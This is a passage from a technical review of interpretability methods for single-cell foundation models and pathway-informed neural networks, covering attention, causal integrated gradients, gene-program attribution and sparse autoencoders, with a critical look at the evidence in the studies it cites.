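Some researchers look for regulatory links inside single-cell foundation models. These models use attention, a mechanism that calculates how much each gene's representation should draw on every other gene. A strong attention link between two genes could be a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this idea on scGPT and Geneformer in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*.

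The main test used Geneformer and data from experiments that suppressed genes one at a time, first in leukaemia cells and then in retinal cells. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the strength of their attention link to it. In a good ranking, the genes whose expression changed would be near the top. The table gives the probability that a changed gene ranks above an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 with random guessing.

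| Ranking | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention link to the suppressed gene | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the suppressed gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance of the gene's own expression | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The best ranking ordered genes by their variance, which is the same whichever other gene the researchers suppress. Its success suggests that some genes change, or are easy to detect as changing, after almost any disturbance. In the leukaemia cells, a model that combined variance with two other simple properties of each gene scored 0.895, and adding either attention or correlation left the score essentially unchanged.

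The retinal cells were a partial exception. Attention did better than correlation there, so it must contain some information that correlation lacks, but it still did worse than variance. In a third experiment, which activated genes in leukaemia cells instead of suppressing them, attention did worse than correlation.

Kendiukhov also disabled some of the 324 units, called heads, that make up Geneformer's attention. Disabling the 50 heads whose links best matched a database of known regulation lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with the predictive information spread across the network instead of concentrated in a few "regulatory" heads.

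These experiments tested attention, not SHAP. SHAP and LRP could succeed where attention fails, because their scores explain a specific prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step of the computation and is not tied to any particular output. The simple baseline is still a useful check for them, since a method for identifying a gene's targets should at least do better than a list of genes that respond to everything.

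### Moving credit upstream

SHAP's low scores for DPY30 and RBBP5 illustrate a general difficulty in finding causes. When a model's inputs include both a cause and its effect, the predictions may depend little on the cause, so the effect gets most of the credit. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, try to correct this by adding information about which genes regulate which to the attribution method.

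Ordinary integrated gradients moves every gene in a straight line from its reference level to its actual level, as if the genes changed independently. The causal version assumes that part of each gene's change comes from its regulators:

xᵢ = cᵢ(regulators of i) + hᵢ

Here cᵢ is the level that the regulators predict for gene *i*, and hᵢ is the remainder. If *F* is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input, the gene's score is

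Rᵢ = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα

The first term is the gene's direct effect, which counts only the part of its change that its regulators don't explain. The second adds the gene's effect on the output through each gene *j* it regulates.

Suppose A′ regulates A, both rise from 0 to 1, and the rise in A′ accounts for 0.9 of the rise in A. If the model uses only A, ordinary integrated gradients gives A a score of 1 and A′ a score of 0. The causal version gives A 0.1 and A′ 0.9, which are also the asymmetric Shapley values in this example. The causal version is much faster than Shapley methods that account for dependence between features, and Michiels and colleagues applied it to datasets with up to 6,941 genes.

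The user has to supply a map of gene regulation in which every link has a direction and there are no loops, although real genes often regulate each other in loops. Extra false links had little effect on the method's accuracy, but missing or reversed links reduced it. The method also assumes that a gene's expression is the sum of its regulators' effect and an unexplained remainder. If an unmeasured factor influences several genes, its effect ends up in their remainders, and the method wrongly attributes it to those genes. The method is also unsuitable for audits, because A′ can score highly in a model that never uses it. Michiels and colleagues describe the method as true to the data instead of the model.

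The method was tested in three settings. On artificial data with known causal effects, it ranked the features at the start of each causal chain almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values, an earlier method that also needs a causal map, came close but took far longer. On simulated single cells with a known regulatory network, it was better than standard methods at finding the transcription factors that drove the cells' development. In both tests, however, the method was given the true causal map.

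The third test used real blood cells, some exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. The map came from OmniPath, a database of published interactions. Causal integrated gradients ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon well above other genes, more clearly than DeepSHAP or ordinary integrated gradients did. The two standard methods were better at finding the genes whose expression changed most, as expected if those genes are mostly effects.

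This third result is encouraging but partly built into the method. A method that passes credit upstream will tend to favour transcription factors, because they are upstream in the map. The list of interferon-responsive factors came from SCENIC, another computational method that relies on existing knowledge of transcription factors. However, Michiels and colleagues show that the scores differ between cells in ways that the map alone cannot explain. They did not suppress any of the top-ranked genes, but recommend doing so before drawing biological or clinical conclusions.

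## Can a prediction be explained by gene programs instead of single genes?

Gene programs can explain a prediction, even when the credit is spread too thinly among their genes to notice in any one of them. Researchers can add up the scores of a program's genes, treat the whole program as one feature, build a neural network around known pathways, or learn the programs from expression data. Two reasonable methods can disagree about the same prediction. Networks built around random gene sets often predict as well as those built around real pathways, so a model's accuracy is not evidence that its programs are the right ones.

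### Adding up the scores of genes

G-DeepSHAP, the version of DeepLIFT that Chen and colleagues designed to average over many reference samples, has a rule for scoring groups of genes. If every gene belongs to exactly one group, a group's score is the sum of its genes' scores:

φ_G = Σ φᵢ, over all genes *i* in group *G*

This reverses dilution, because it puts the credit that a group's genes share back together.

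In pathway databases, many genes belong to several pathways and others to none. The G-DeepSHAP rule puts the unlisted genes in a residual group and rescales all the group scores so that they add up to the prediction. Suppose the genes of one pathway score 0.6 in total and the unlisted genes score 0.4. If the database contains the same pathway twice under different names, the group scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.6 instead of 1. Dividing each by 1.6 gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, so the residual group loses more than a third of its score even though it shares no genes with the others.

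Positive and negative scores can also cancel. If half the genes in a program push the prediction up and the other half push it down by the same amount, the program scores zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

Chen and colleagues applied the rule to two neural networks, one predicting Alzheimer's disease and the other the stage of breast tumours. The gene sets it highlighted included the citric acid cycle for Alzheimer's and purine metabolism for both diseases. Earlier studies had linked these processes to the diseases, but this is weak support because such links are easy to find for central parts of metabolism.

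### Testing a ranking for enrichment

Enrichment analysis uses the order of the genes instead of adding up their scores. It moves down a ranking of *m* genes, keeping a running total that rises by 1/|S| at each gene in the set *S* and falls by 1/(*m* − |S|) at every other gene. The enrichment score is the total's greatest distance from zero, which is close to 1 if the set's genes are bunched near the top or bottom and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. Some versions give more weight to genes with larger scores.

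Enrichment analysis can reveal a program that a top-*k* list would miss. If a program's 200 genes occupy ranks 1,001 to 1,200 out of 16,000, none of them would appear in a top-50 list, but the program's enrichment score would be about 0.94. But enrichment does not measure how much of the prediction the program accounts for, because the 200 genes' attribution scores could all be tiny. A program with one dominant gene and 199 unimportant ones can also have a large summed score with almost no enrichment.

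*DeepDTF* ranks genes by SHAP score in a model of drug response and tests the ranking for enriched gene sets, on the grounds that lists of single genes are unstable. Genes associated with drug sensitivity were enriched for the p53 and Wnt pathways, among others, and genes associated with resistance were enriched for DNA repair. The paper presents this as "strong face validity", meaning the results look plausible. But the gene sets came from a collection of 50 well-known biological processes, many of them important in cancer, so most results would have looked plausible. *DeepDTF* also describes the pathway results as more robust than the gene list, but does not test this by retraining the model.

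### Treating a program as one player

Another approach is to make each program a single player in the Shapley game, so that all its genes join a coalition together. Van de Wiel and colleagues did this when they scored 500 genes as a single feature alongside tumour stage and age.

The result can differ from the sum of the gene scores. Let a model compute

f = min(1, a₁ + a₂ + b)

where a₁ and a₂ are the genes of program A, and b is the only gene in program B. All three are at 1, and the reference is 0. Any one of them is enough to produce the full output, so whichever gene joins first adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each gene therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, which makes 2/3 for program A and 1/3 for program B. But if the programs join as wholes, whichever comes first adds 1, so each gets 1/2.

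The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, also scores individual genes, and the scores of the genes in a program add up to the program's score. It averages each gene's contribution only over orders in which the members of a program join consecutively.

| Method | a₁ | a₂ | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of genes, added up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
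| Shapley values of programs | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding up the interventional SHAP values of a program's genes gives the same score as treating the program as a single feature if the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each program, as in a linear regression. The two scores can differ when programs substitute for each other, as here, or have an effect only in combination.

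Summing the credit of a program's genes tends to favour large programs. If program A had 200 interchangeable genes, it would get 200/201 of the credit, even though gene b would still be sufficient on its own. Measuring more of a pathway's genes would make the pathway look more important. Treating each program as a single player avoids this, but the result depends on how the researcher groups genes into programs. If a₁ and a₂ counted as separate programs, program B's share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, so credit would be diluted across programs instead of genes.

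Scoring whole programs also makes the artificial inputs used to compute interventional values more realistic, because a program's genes always come from the same patient. The combination of programs may still be unrealistic.

Overlapping programs complicate the Shapley calculation because a shared gene can't be added twice. One solution is to treat the gene as known once any program containing it has been added. Two programs that share most of their genes then become near-substitutes and split the credit between them.

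### Building pathways into the network

Gene programs can also be built into the model. In P-NET, which makes predictions from mutations in patients' tumours, the hidden nodes stand for genes and pathways, and the connections follow a pathway database, so researchers can score a pathway by scoring its node.

*PAUSE* (Janizek, Spiro and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to autoencoders, which compress their input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and then reconstruct the input from them. In its main design, each pathway has a module with its own latent variables. A gene is connected only to the modules of pathways that include it, and the network adds up the modules' outputs to reconstruct the expression data.

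PAUSE scores a pathway by how much it helps with the reconstruction. If *x* is the observed expression, *z* the latent variables and *g*(*z*) the reconstruction, the error is ℓ(*z*) = ‖*x* − *g*(*z*)‖². PAUSE applies integrated gradients to this error:

φᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) ∫ ∂ℓ(z′ + α(z − z′))/∂zᵢ dα

where z′ is a reference, such as the average of each latent variable, and α runs from 0 to 1. The scores add up to the change in error between the reference and the actual values, so they show how much of the variation in expression each pathway explains. No disease label or other outcome is involved.

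Janizek and colleagues tested the rankings with two benchmarks. The impute benchmark replaces the latent variables of the highest-ranked pathways with their averages and measures how quickly the error rises. The retrain benchmark trains new networks using only the highest-ranked pathways and measures how quickly the error falls as more are added. The three datasets covered human blood cells treated with interferon-β, intestinal cells from mice infected with a parasitic worm, and a human T cell line before and after activation. PAUSE beat all four alternatives on both benchmarks and all three datasets, in each of ten splits of the data. The alternatives included a random ranking and a method that used labels marking cells as treated or untreated. Three more datasets gave the same result.

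The retrain result is stronger evidence than the impute result, because PAUSE scores are shares of the same error that the impute benchmark measures. Neither benchmark tests whether the pathways are biologically correct. PAUSE also scored best on the impute benchmark with an ordinary autoencoder that had no pathway information, which suggests that it ranks latent variables well whatever they represent.

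PAUSE can give a low rank to pathways that distinguish two groups of cells but account for little of the overall variation. In the infected mice, a pathway for presenting fragments of pathogens to the immune system was among the ten best at separating infected from healthy cells, but PAUSE did not rank it highly. Janizek and colleagues recommend ranking pathways by both measures when the cells' group labels are available.

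They also applied PAUSE to brain samples from several studies of Alzheimer's disease. The top pathway was oxidative phosphorylation, by which mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy. Four of the 20 most important genes for its top latent variable encode parts of Complex I, which belongs to this pathway. The team then silenced 13 related genes in worms that become paralysed as they accumulate a toxic protein found in Alzheimer's. Silencing each gene delayed paralysis, often by as much as silencing a gene already known to have a strong effect.

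This is better evidence than a literature search, but the only controls were untreated worms and that known gene. Without tests of genes from low-ranked pathways, we can't tell how much the ranking helped. Silencing Complex I may also have triggered a protective response, so Complex I might not contribute to the damage.

### Learning programs from perturbed cells

Programs learned from data don't depend on a database. A common method is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates an expression matrix *X*, with one row per cell, as the product of two smaller matrices:

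X ≈ W H

*W* gives the activity of each program in each cell, and *H* gives the weight of each gene in each program. No entry can be negative, so programs can add to a gene's expression but not subtract from it. A gene can have weight in several programs, so the method can handle overlapping programs. Because the result can depend on the random starting point, the consensus version runs the factorisation many times and combines the programs that recur. The researcher still has to choose how many programs to look for.

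Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, used this method to explain genetic effects on red blood cells. In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Jonathan Pritchard, who co-led the study, says the problem is how to think about biology when thousands of genes with different functions affect one trait. The team used data from an earlier study of nearly 10,000 genes in a line of leukaemia cells. That study used Perturb-seq, an experiment that suppresses one gene per cell and then measures the expression of the others.

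Ota and colleagues settled on 60 programs, each enriched for at least one known biological category. For 55 programs, they found a transcription factor that tended to bind near the program's genes and whose suppression changed the program's activity.

To link programs to traits, they used data from about 450,000 people on rare variants that disable a gene. For each program they calculated two quantities:

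- the average effect on the trait of disabling the program's own genes
- the correlation, across all suppressed genes, between a gene's effect on the program and its effect on the trait

The first quantity describes the program's genes and the second describes its regulators. For the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell, the two quantities agreed on the haemoglobin synthesis program but not on some others. Regulators that increase the activity of the S-phase program, which is active while a cell copies its DNA, tended to raise this amount, whereas the program's own genes tended to lower it. For autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own components, the regulators had a strong effect, but the program's genes had no effect on average.

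Ota and colleagues suggest that losing an S-phase regulator changes how long cells spend in that phase, while losing one of the program's genes makes cell division faulty. They treat expression of the autophagy genes as a proxy for the process, not as a step between the regulators and the trait. A program with a high score may be a good marker of a process that other genes control, so the score is not a reason to target the program's genes with a drug.

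The final model for haemoglobin used five programs and three sets of regulators. It correctly predicted the direction of effect for 43 of the 59 top genes, significantly better than chance. It also suggests why the gene SUPT5H has one of the largest effects, which a list of top genes would not show. SUPT5H activates haemoglobin synthesis and inhibits both autophagy and a program for cell division, and all three effects raise haemoglobin.

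This explains a trait rather than a trained model's prediction, and it requires perturbation data from a suitable cell type. The leukaemia data were informative about red blood cells but had little relation to the genetics of lymphocyte counts. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* has since targeted 7,664 genes in human T cells, which may make similar models of immune traits possible.

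### Finding combinations without programs

Ciaperoni and colleagues worry that building pathways into a model steers it towards mechanisms that biologists already know. Their method, ILLUME+, starts with single genes and looks for combinations of them without using a database. They tested it on their models of drug response in cancer cell lines.

Boruta first reduced about 18,000 genes to between 776 and 2,774, depending on the drug. The team loosened its usual rule, so that a gene had to beat only 90% of the shuffled genes instead of all of them, and kept the undecided genes too. ILLUME+ then learns 96 latent features, each a weighted sum of genes, with weights that vary between cell lines. It uses these features to fit a simple model that imitates the original one. If the simple model is a logistic regression, the score of gene *i* is

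ψᵢ = Σ_l β_l W_li

where β_l is the weight of latent feature *l* in the regression and W_li is the weight of gene *i* in that feature.

For 20 drugs, ILLUME+ ranked the drugs' known targets higher than SHAP or LIME did. It also ranked genes in pathways related to how each drug works higher than SHAP did, though the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.046) and LIME did about as well as ILLUME+. Its scores were more stable than those of either method, meaning that similar cell lines with the same prediction got more similar explanations.

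The test covers only the easier cases. The team chose these 20 drugs from a set of 151 because Boruta had kept all their known targets. For the other 131, at least one target had been removed before the explanation began. Boruta may have been right to remove those targets, because the response to a drug need not depend on how strongly the cell expresses the drug's target. The advantage in stability is partly built in, since ILLUME+ is trained to vary smoothly between similar inputs, and an explanation that never changed would get a perfect stability score. The models were also weak, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the three classes) of 0.47, compared with about 0.33 for guessing.

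To find pairs of genes that work together, ILLUME+ imitates the model with decision trees and turns them into rules, such as "if gene A is above one level and gene B is below another, the cell line is resistant". It then compares how often two genes occur in the same rule with how often they would by chance:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If each gene appears in 10% of the rules and both appear together in 3%, the lift is 3. For all 20 drugs, the 1,000 pairs with the highest lift shared more pathway neighbours than the 1,000 with the lowest. Ranking pairs by SHAP interaction scores gave the same result for only 40% of the drugs.

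The pairs grouped into pathways much less well. Ciaperoni and colleagues linked the genes into a network and tested whether pathways related to each drug formed tight clusters. At the 5% significance level, about 8% of pathways did so in sensitive cells and 6.5% in resistant ones, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

One reason may be that the rule-producing version of ILLUME+ allows at most two genes in each latent feature, to keep the rules short. A rule can combine several features, and one for resistance to the drug erlotinib involves six genes, but no single feature can represent a program of 200 genes. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest extending the method to larger combinations.

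### When random pathways work as well

*Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) compares networks built from real pathways with networks built from random gene sets in several learning tasks, and reports that the random versions often predicted equally well or better. The two kinds of network also ranked features similarly. The paper attributes the benefit of pathway-based networks mainly to their having fewer connections, which helps prevent overfitting, and finds that the best number of connections may differ from the number that pathways provide.

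Redundancy makes this result less surprising. A node connected to 100 random genes can pick up the same signal as one connected to a real pathway, like the random gene sets that Venet and colleagues tested on breast cancer. Equal accuracy therefore cannot show whether the pathways are right or wrong.

The similar rankings are a more serious problem. If a network with meaningless gene groups identifies much the same genes, the real pathways have contributed little to finding them. The pathways mainly add names, and a name such as "DNA repair" makes a node look like an explanation even when a node for a random group would have scored as highly.

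In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) examined P-NET's node scores. They found that the interpretations varied when they retrained the network and were susceptible to biases in the pathway knowledge. Biologists have studied some genes and pathways far more than others, so some nodes have many more connections and could score highly regardless of the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny had earlier found similar problems in networks trained on single-cell expression data.

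Findings can also follow from the choice of pathways. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *FR-BINN*, built a network around genes related to the Fenton reaction, in which iron helps produce damaging oxygen compounds. They used it to study why some chronic inflammatory diseases lead to cancer more often than others, and concluded that the two groups differ in energy metabolism, oxidative stress and the regulation of acidity. These may be real differences, but they are close to what the researchers built into the network. The team compared the network's accuracy with that of standard methods such as random forests, which does not test whether Fenton genes were a better choice than another set. They also used a language model to remove top-ranked genes with weak links to cancer, so the remaining genes' known links to cancer are not independent support.

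*A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* reports that researchers commonly present an explanation's match with known biology as evidence that the model is plausible. It notes that even untrained networks can produce explanations that look meaningful. The review still favours networks with sparse, biologically based connections, because they let researchers trace a prediction through parts with biological meaning.

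Researchers can reduce these problems without giving up pathways. Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose a way to control for unstable and biased scores, and report that it makes interpretations more specific. A simple check is to retrain the network many times with real and random pathways, and trust a pathway's score only if it is consistently higher than the scores of random sets with the same number of genes and connections.

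PAUSE partly addresses the bias towards known pathways by adding a module connected to every gene. Janizek and colleagues tested this on the blood cells treated with interferon-β by removing the pathways related to interferon. The genes that mattered most to the extra module were then enriched for the missing pathways. When they removed a pathway unrelated to the treatment, the module's top genes showed no enrichment. The extra module can therefore recover a missing program that causes a lot of variation, although the researchers caution that it may not always do so.

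Learning gene programs from data initially avoids the bias, but the bias can return when researchers name the programs. They usually look for enriched categories in a database, so a program that matches nothing known is easy to dismiss as noise.

### Is a short list of programs sparse?

A list of five programs is a sparse explanation because it names few things, and Chen and colleagues recommend grouping correlated genes as a way to "impose sparsity". Unlike a single gene, a program can stand for hundreds of genes, so the list can be short without leaving out most of the signal.

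The way researchers chose the programs determines whether the short list reflects the biology, and the warning from Giannone and colleagues about units chosen after seeing the data applies to programs too. Ota and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they learned their 60 programs from perturbed cells, without using the blood trait data.

Variables that represent the same program can also behave differently. PAUSE gave the T-cell receptor pathway four latent variables. Two of them depended most on the same two genes, PTPRC and PTPN22, but were almost uncorrelated. The genes had opposite effects on one variable and effects in the same direction on the other, and only the latter variable distinguished activated T cells from resting ones. Reporting only that the pathway was important would have left out this difference, so it helps to list the main genes and the direction of their effects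 under each program.

Gene programs can be redundant too. In the blood cells treated with interferon-β, PAUSE's ten highest-ranked pathways included cytokine signalling, interferon signalling, and interferon alpha/beta signalling. The database nests each later pathway in the one before it, so these three of the ten captured largely the same signal.

Programs therefore raise the same choice between a minimal and a complete list. In Ota and colleagues' study of haemoglobin, many of the genes that regulate the S-phase program also regulate the program for the later stages of cell division, in the opposite direction. The S-phase program was associated with haemoglobin when they tested it alone, but not when their model also included the later program. A minimal list would drop the S-phase program, which a complete list would keep.

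## What do sparse autoencoders find inside single-cell models?

In single-cell models, sparse autoencoders find many features that match known cell types and processes, but little sign that the models have learned which genes regulate which. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature can represent a gene program, so an explanation with few features can still cover many genes. But a feature does not always correspond to a single biological signal, and researchers usually name it from a short list of genes.

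### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network's activations are lists of numbers, with one number for each artificial neuron. A neuron often responds to several unrelated signals, each of which is often spread across many neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a network represent more signals than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the signals. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, gives the basic form:

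z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The encoder, in the first line, turns the activations *x* into a longer list *z*, which holds the strength of each feature. The decoder, in the second line, uses the features to reconstruct the activations. Each column of W₂ is a dictionary entry, the direction in which one feature moves the activations. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The lasso has the same kind of penalty, but here it applies to feature strengths instead of gene coefficients, so a different small set of features can be active for each input. The TopK version has no penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features.

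Suppose a model has two neurons, and the dictionary contains the direction (1, 0) for T cells and (0, 1) for cell division. Reconstructing a dividing T cell with activations (0.7, 0.7) takes 0.7 of each feature, at a penalty of 1.4λ. If the dictionary also contained (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone would reconstruct the cell's activations at a penalty of about λ. The penalty therefore favors a separate feature for dividing T cells, even though two simpler features already describe them.

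In a sparse autoencoder, sparsity applies to features instead of genes. The penalty is no higher for a feature that represents 200 co-regulated genes than for one that represents a single gene, so it doesn't favor leaving out redundant genes. In Schuster's autoencoder for bone marrow cells, an average cell activated about 186 of the 5,318 working features. Geneformer has separate activations for every gene in a cell, so an autoencoder that allows 32 features per gene can use far more than 32 for the whole cell.

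Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the 20 or so genes that activate it most. If the feature represents a program of 200 genes, they are naming it based on a tenth of them.

### An atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, the two models from the earlier evaluation of attention. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 leukaemia cells, and the scGPT activations came from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

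| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Neurons per layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Dictionary entries per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Working features in all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with an annotation | 52.4% | 31.0% |

The feature totals are weak evidence about the models, because Kendiukhov set the size of each dictionary at four times the number of neurons in a layer. Geneformer's 18 dictionaries have 4,608 entries each, or 82,944 in total, and all but 419 of those entries were active at least once. Kendiukhov divides the total by the 1,152 neurons of a single layer and reports that Geneformer compresses its concepts more than 70-fold. But the total covers 18 layers, and each layer has only four dictionary entries per neuron.

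To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov tested whether its top 20 genes overlapped more than expected with gene sets in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. Many features had a clear theme. For example, one in Geneformer's first layer responded most strongly to CDK1, CDC20 and other cell-division genes.

Annotations alone are weak evidence, because genes that vary together often share a pathway, whatever a model has learned. Comparing autoencoder features with the model's raw activations is more informative. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* did this for another model, AIDO.Cell, and found significant annotations for about 64% of autoencoder features but only 34% of raw activations. The autoencoder therefore seems to separate signals that the neurons mix together.

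A feature can also have too many annotations to be informative. Schuster's automated method found at least one annotation for 82% of the working features in the bone marrow autoencoder, but the average was about 95 terms per feature. Many terms in the database overlap, so 95 terms don't necessarily mean 95 different functions. Still, with so many terms, it is easy to pick one that fits an attractive story.

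Some features reflect how a cell was measured rather than the cell itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* examined scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer and found both biological and technical signals. By changing features, the researchers could reduce unwanted technical effects in a model's output while preserving the main biological signal. A feature with no annotation may therefore reflect a difference between experiments rather than noise or new biology.

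Kendiukhov also tested whether the features affect the model's output by removing 50 well-annotated features, one at a time, from one of Geneformer's later layers. The test compared the change in output for genes that matched the removed feature's annotation with the change for other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, so the annotations did describe part of what these features do in the model. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which means removing the features had no specific effect on matching genes. Kendiukhov suggests this was because the scGPT test used the same placeholder expression value for every gene.

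### What "invisible" means

Kendiukhov reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds perpendicular axes in order of how much variation they capture. A feature counts as invisible if the cosine of the angle between its direction and each of the top 50 axes in its layer is no more than 0.7. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This is a much narrower claim than saying that SVD misses nearly everything in the model.

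A feature can be "invisible" by this definition even if a few SVD axes describe it completely. For example, a feature whose direction is an equal mixture of the first three axes has a cosine of 0.58 with each, which is low enough to qualify. All 1,152 axes together can describe any direction in the layer.

The high percentage is also largely a result of the dictionary's size. The features' directions are almost perpendicular to each other, and if they were exactly perpendicular, at most two could have a cosine above 0.7 with the same axis. Fifty axes could then match about 100 of the 4,608 features in a layer, or 2%, so nearly all features would count as invisible whatever they represented.

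Kendiukhov found that the autoencoders accounted for 77–85% of the variation in activations, compared with 31–38% for the top 50 SVD axes. But the autoencoders had an advantage because they could use 4,608 directions. The difference in annotation rates is more informative. Of the features that matched no axis, 52.5% had annotations, compared with 14.3% of those that matched one. Single SVD axes may be hard to name even where they capture the information.

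Schuster compared the methods on simulated expression data with known hidden variables. In the simulation, cell type and laboratory batch modify a set of core programs, which determine the gene counts. The autoencoder's features almost perfectly matched the counts and the variables that directly produced them, but no single feature matched an original program. SVD and two similar methods recovered the known variables about as well as the autoencoder did. Schuster sees the autoencoder's advantages as finding features that nobody thought to look for and providing a convenient way to alter them.

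### Pathways but little regulation

The atlas includes a direct test of whether Geneformer's features reflect gene regulation. Kendiukhov used data from leukaemia cells in which an earlier experiment had suppressed one gene at a time. The test covered 100 of those genes, including 48 transcription factors with targets listed in a database. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the transcription factor's known targets in only three of the 48 cases.

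Kendiukhov then trained new autoencoders on a mixture of leukaemia cells and cells from several tissues, in case the leukaemia cells had been too uniform. Five transcription factors passed in the best of four layers, and none of them was among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the test could easily have missed real regulation. It used only 20 cells per suppressed gene, and on average fewer than three features changed. If 20 genes represent each feature, a factor's targets could be found among only about 50 genes. The database also lists only some of the true targets. A weak test would give poor results with both autoencoders even if Geneformer had learned some regulation. No factor passed with both autoencoders, which also suggests that some of the few successes were due to chance.

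A larger test gave a similar result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed features one at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. Kendiukhov then used each link between two features to predict whether suppressing a top gene from the first would raise or lower a top gene from the second. Across 282,250 gene pairs, the predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.04. Of the 599 suppressed genes, 6% had significantly more correctly predicted targets than expected, at a threshold that 5% would pass by chance.

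The links did better at the level of whole processes, where Geneformer and scGPT had 1,142 pairs of linked processes in common, about 11 times as many as expected by chance. Some of these pairs linked cholesterol production to the production of related molecules. Two models trained on similar data could agree simply because the same processes rise and fall together in both sets of cells. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the features' gene lists reflect co-expression, so the predictions about gene pairs do too.

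These results agree with the earlier finding that attention mostly follows co-expression. But the atlas, the circuit studies and the attention evaluation are all by Kendiukhov, and they use the same models and much of the same leukaemia data. Any flaw in the shared data or methods could affect all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

### Removing several features at once

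Sparse features can still be connected to many others. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 features in one layer of Geneformer and measured the effect on three later layers. On average, removing one feature significantly changed 343 others. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections had no annotation, so studies that examine only well-annotated features can miss some of the most influential ones.

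Kendiukhov also removed related features together to see whether their effects added up. The size of an effect, *d*, is the average change in a later feature divided by a standard deviation. For features A and B, the redundancy ratio is

R = |d_AB| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

where d_AB is the effect of removing both. Suppose removing A has an effect of 1, and so does removing B. If the effects added up, removing both would have an effect of 2 and the ratio would be 1. If removing both has an effect of only 1.48, the ratio is 1.48/2 = 0.74.

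The median ratio for 20 pairs of features from the same pathway was 0.74. For triplets, the ratio is the effect of removing all three features divided by the sum of their separate effects. It averaged 0.59 across seven triplets from single pathways. Once two features were removed, removing the third usually made little further difference. Only seven of 5,000 measured effects were larger than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer's circuits are highly redundant and that the redundancy increases as more features are removed.

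The ratio may not support this conclusion, because dividing by a standard deviation can make additive effects look redundant. The tracing method in the companion circuit study keeps a running mean and variance of the changes across cells, so *d* probably uses the standard deviation of those changes. Suppose removing A or B alone causes an average change of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the changes are independent and add up exactly. Removing both then causes an average change of 2 with a standard deviation of √2, so *d* is 1.41 and the ratio is 0.71. For three such features the ratio is 0.58. These ratios are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, even though the features in this example are not redundant.

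A low ratio can also arise when features form a chain, even if none could replace another. Each triplet combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11. If the layer 5 feature depends on the layer 0 feature, removing the layer 0 feature already weakens the layer 5 feature, so also removing the latter has little further effect.

If two features were true substitutes, removing both would have a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, as in the earlier model with two interchangeable genes. Kendiukhov's test would classify this as synergy, not redundancy. Almost no such cases appeared, which suggests that few of the tested features were complete backups for each other.

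Another triplet combined features for DNA damage and cell division. If the ratio measured information shared within a pathway, this triplet should have scored higher than the others, but it scored 0.56, slightly below their average. This is weak evidence, because it is only one triplet and the two processes are closely related. A clearer test would compare the average changes, without dividing by a standard deviation, for features in the same layer.

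### From a concept back to its genes

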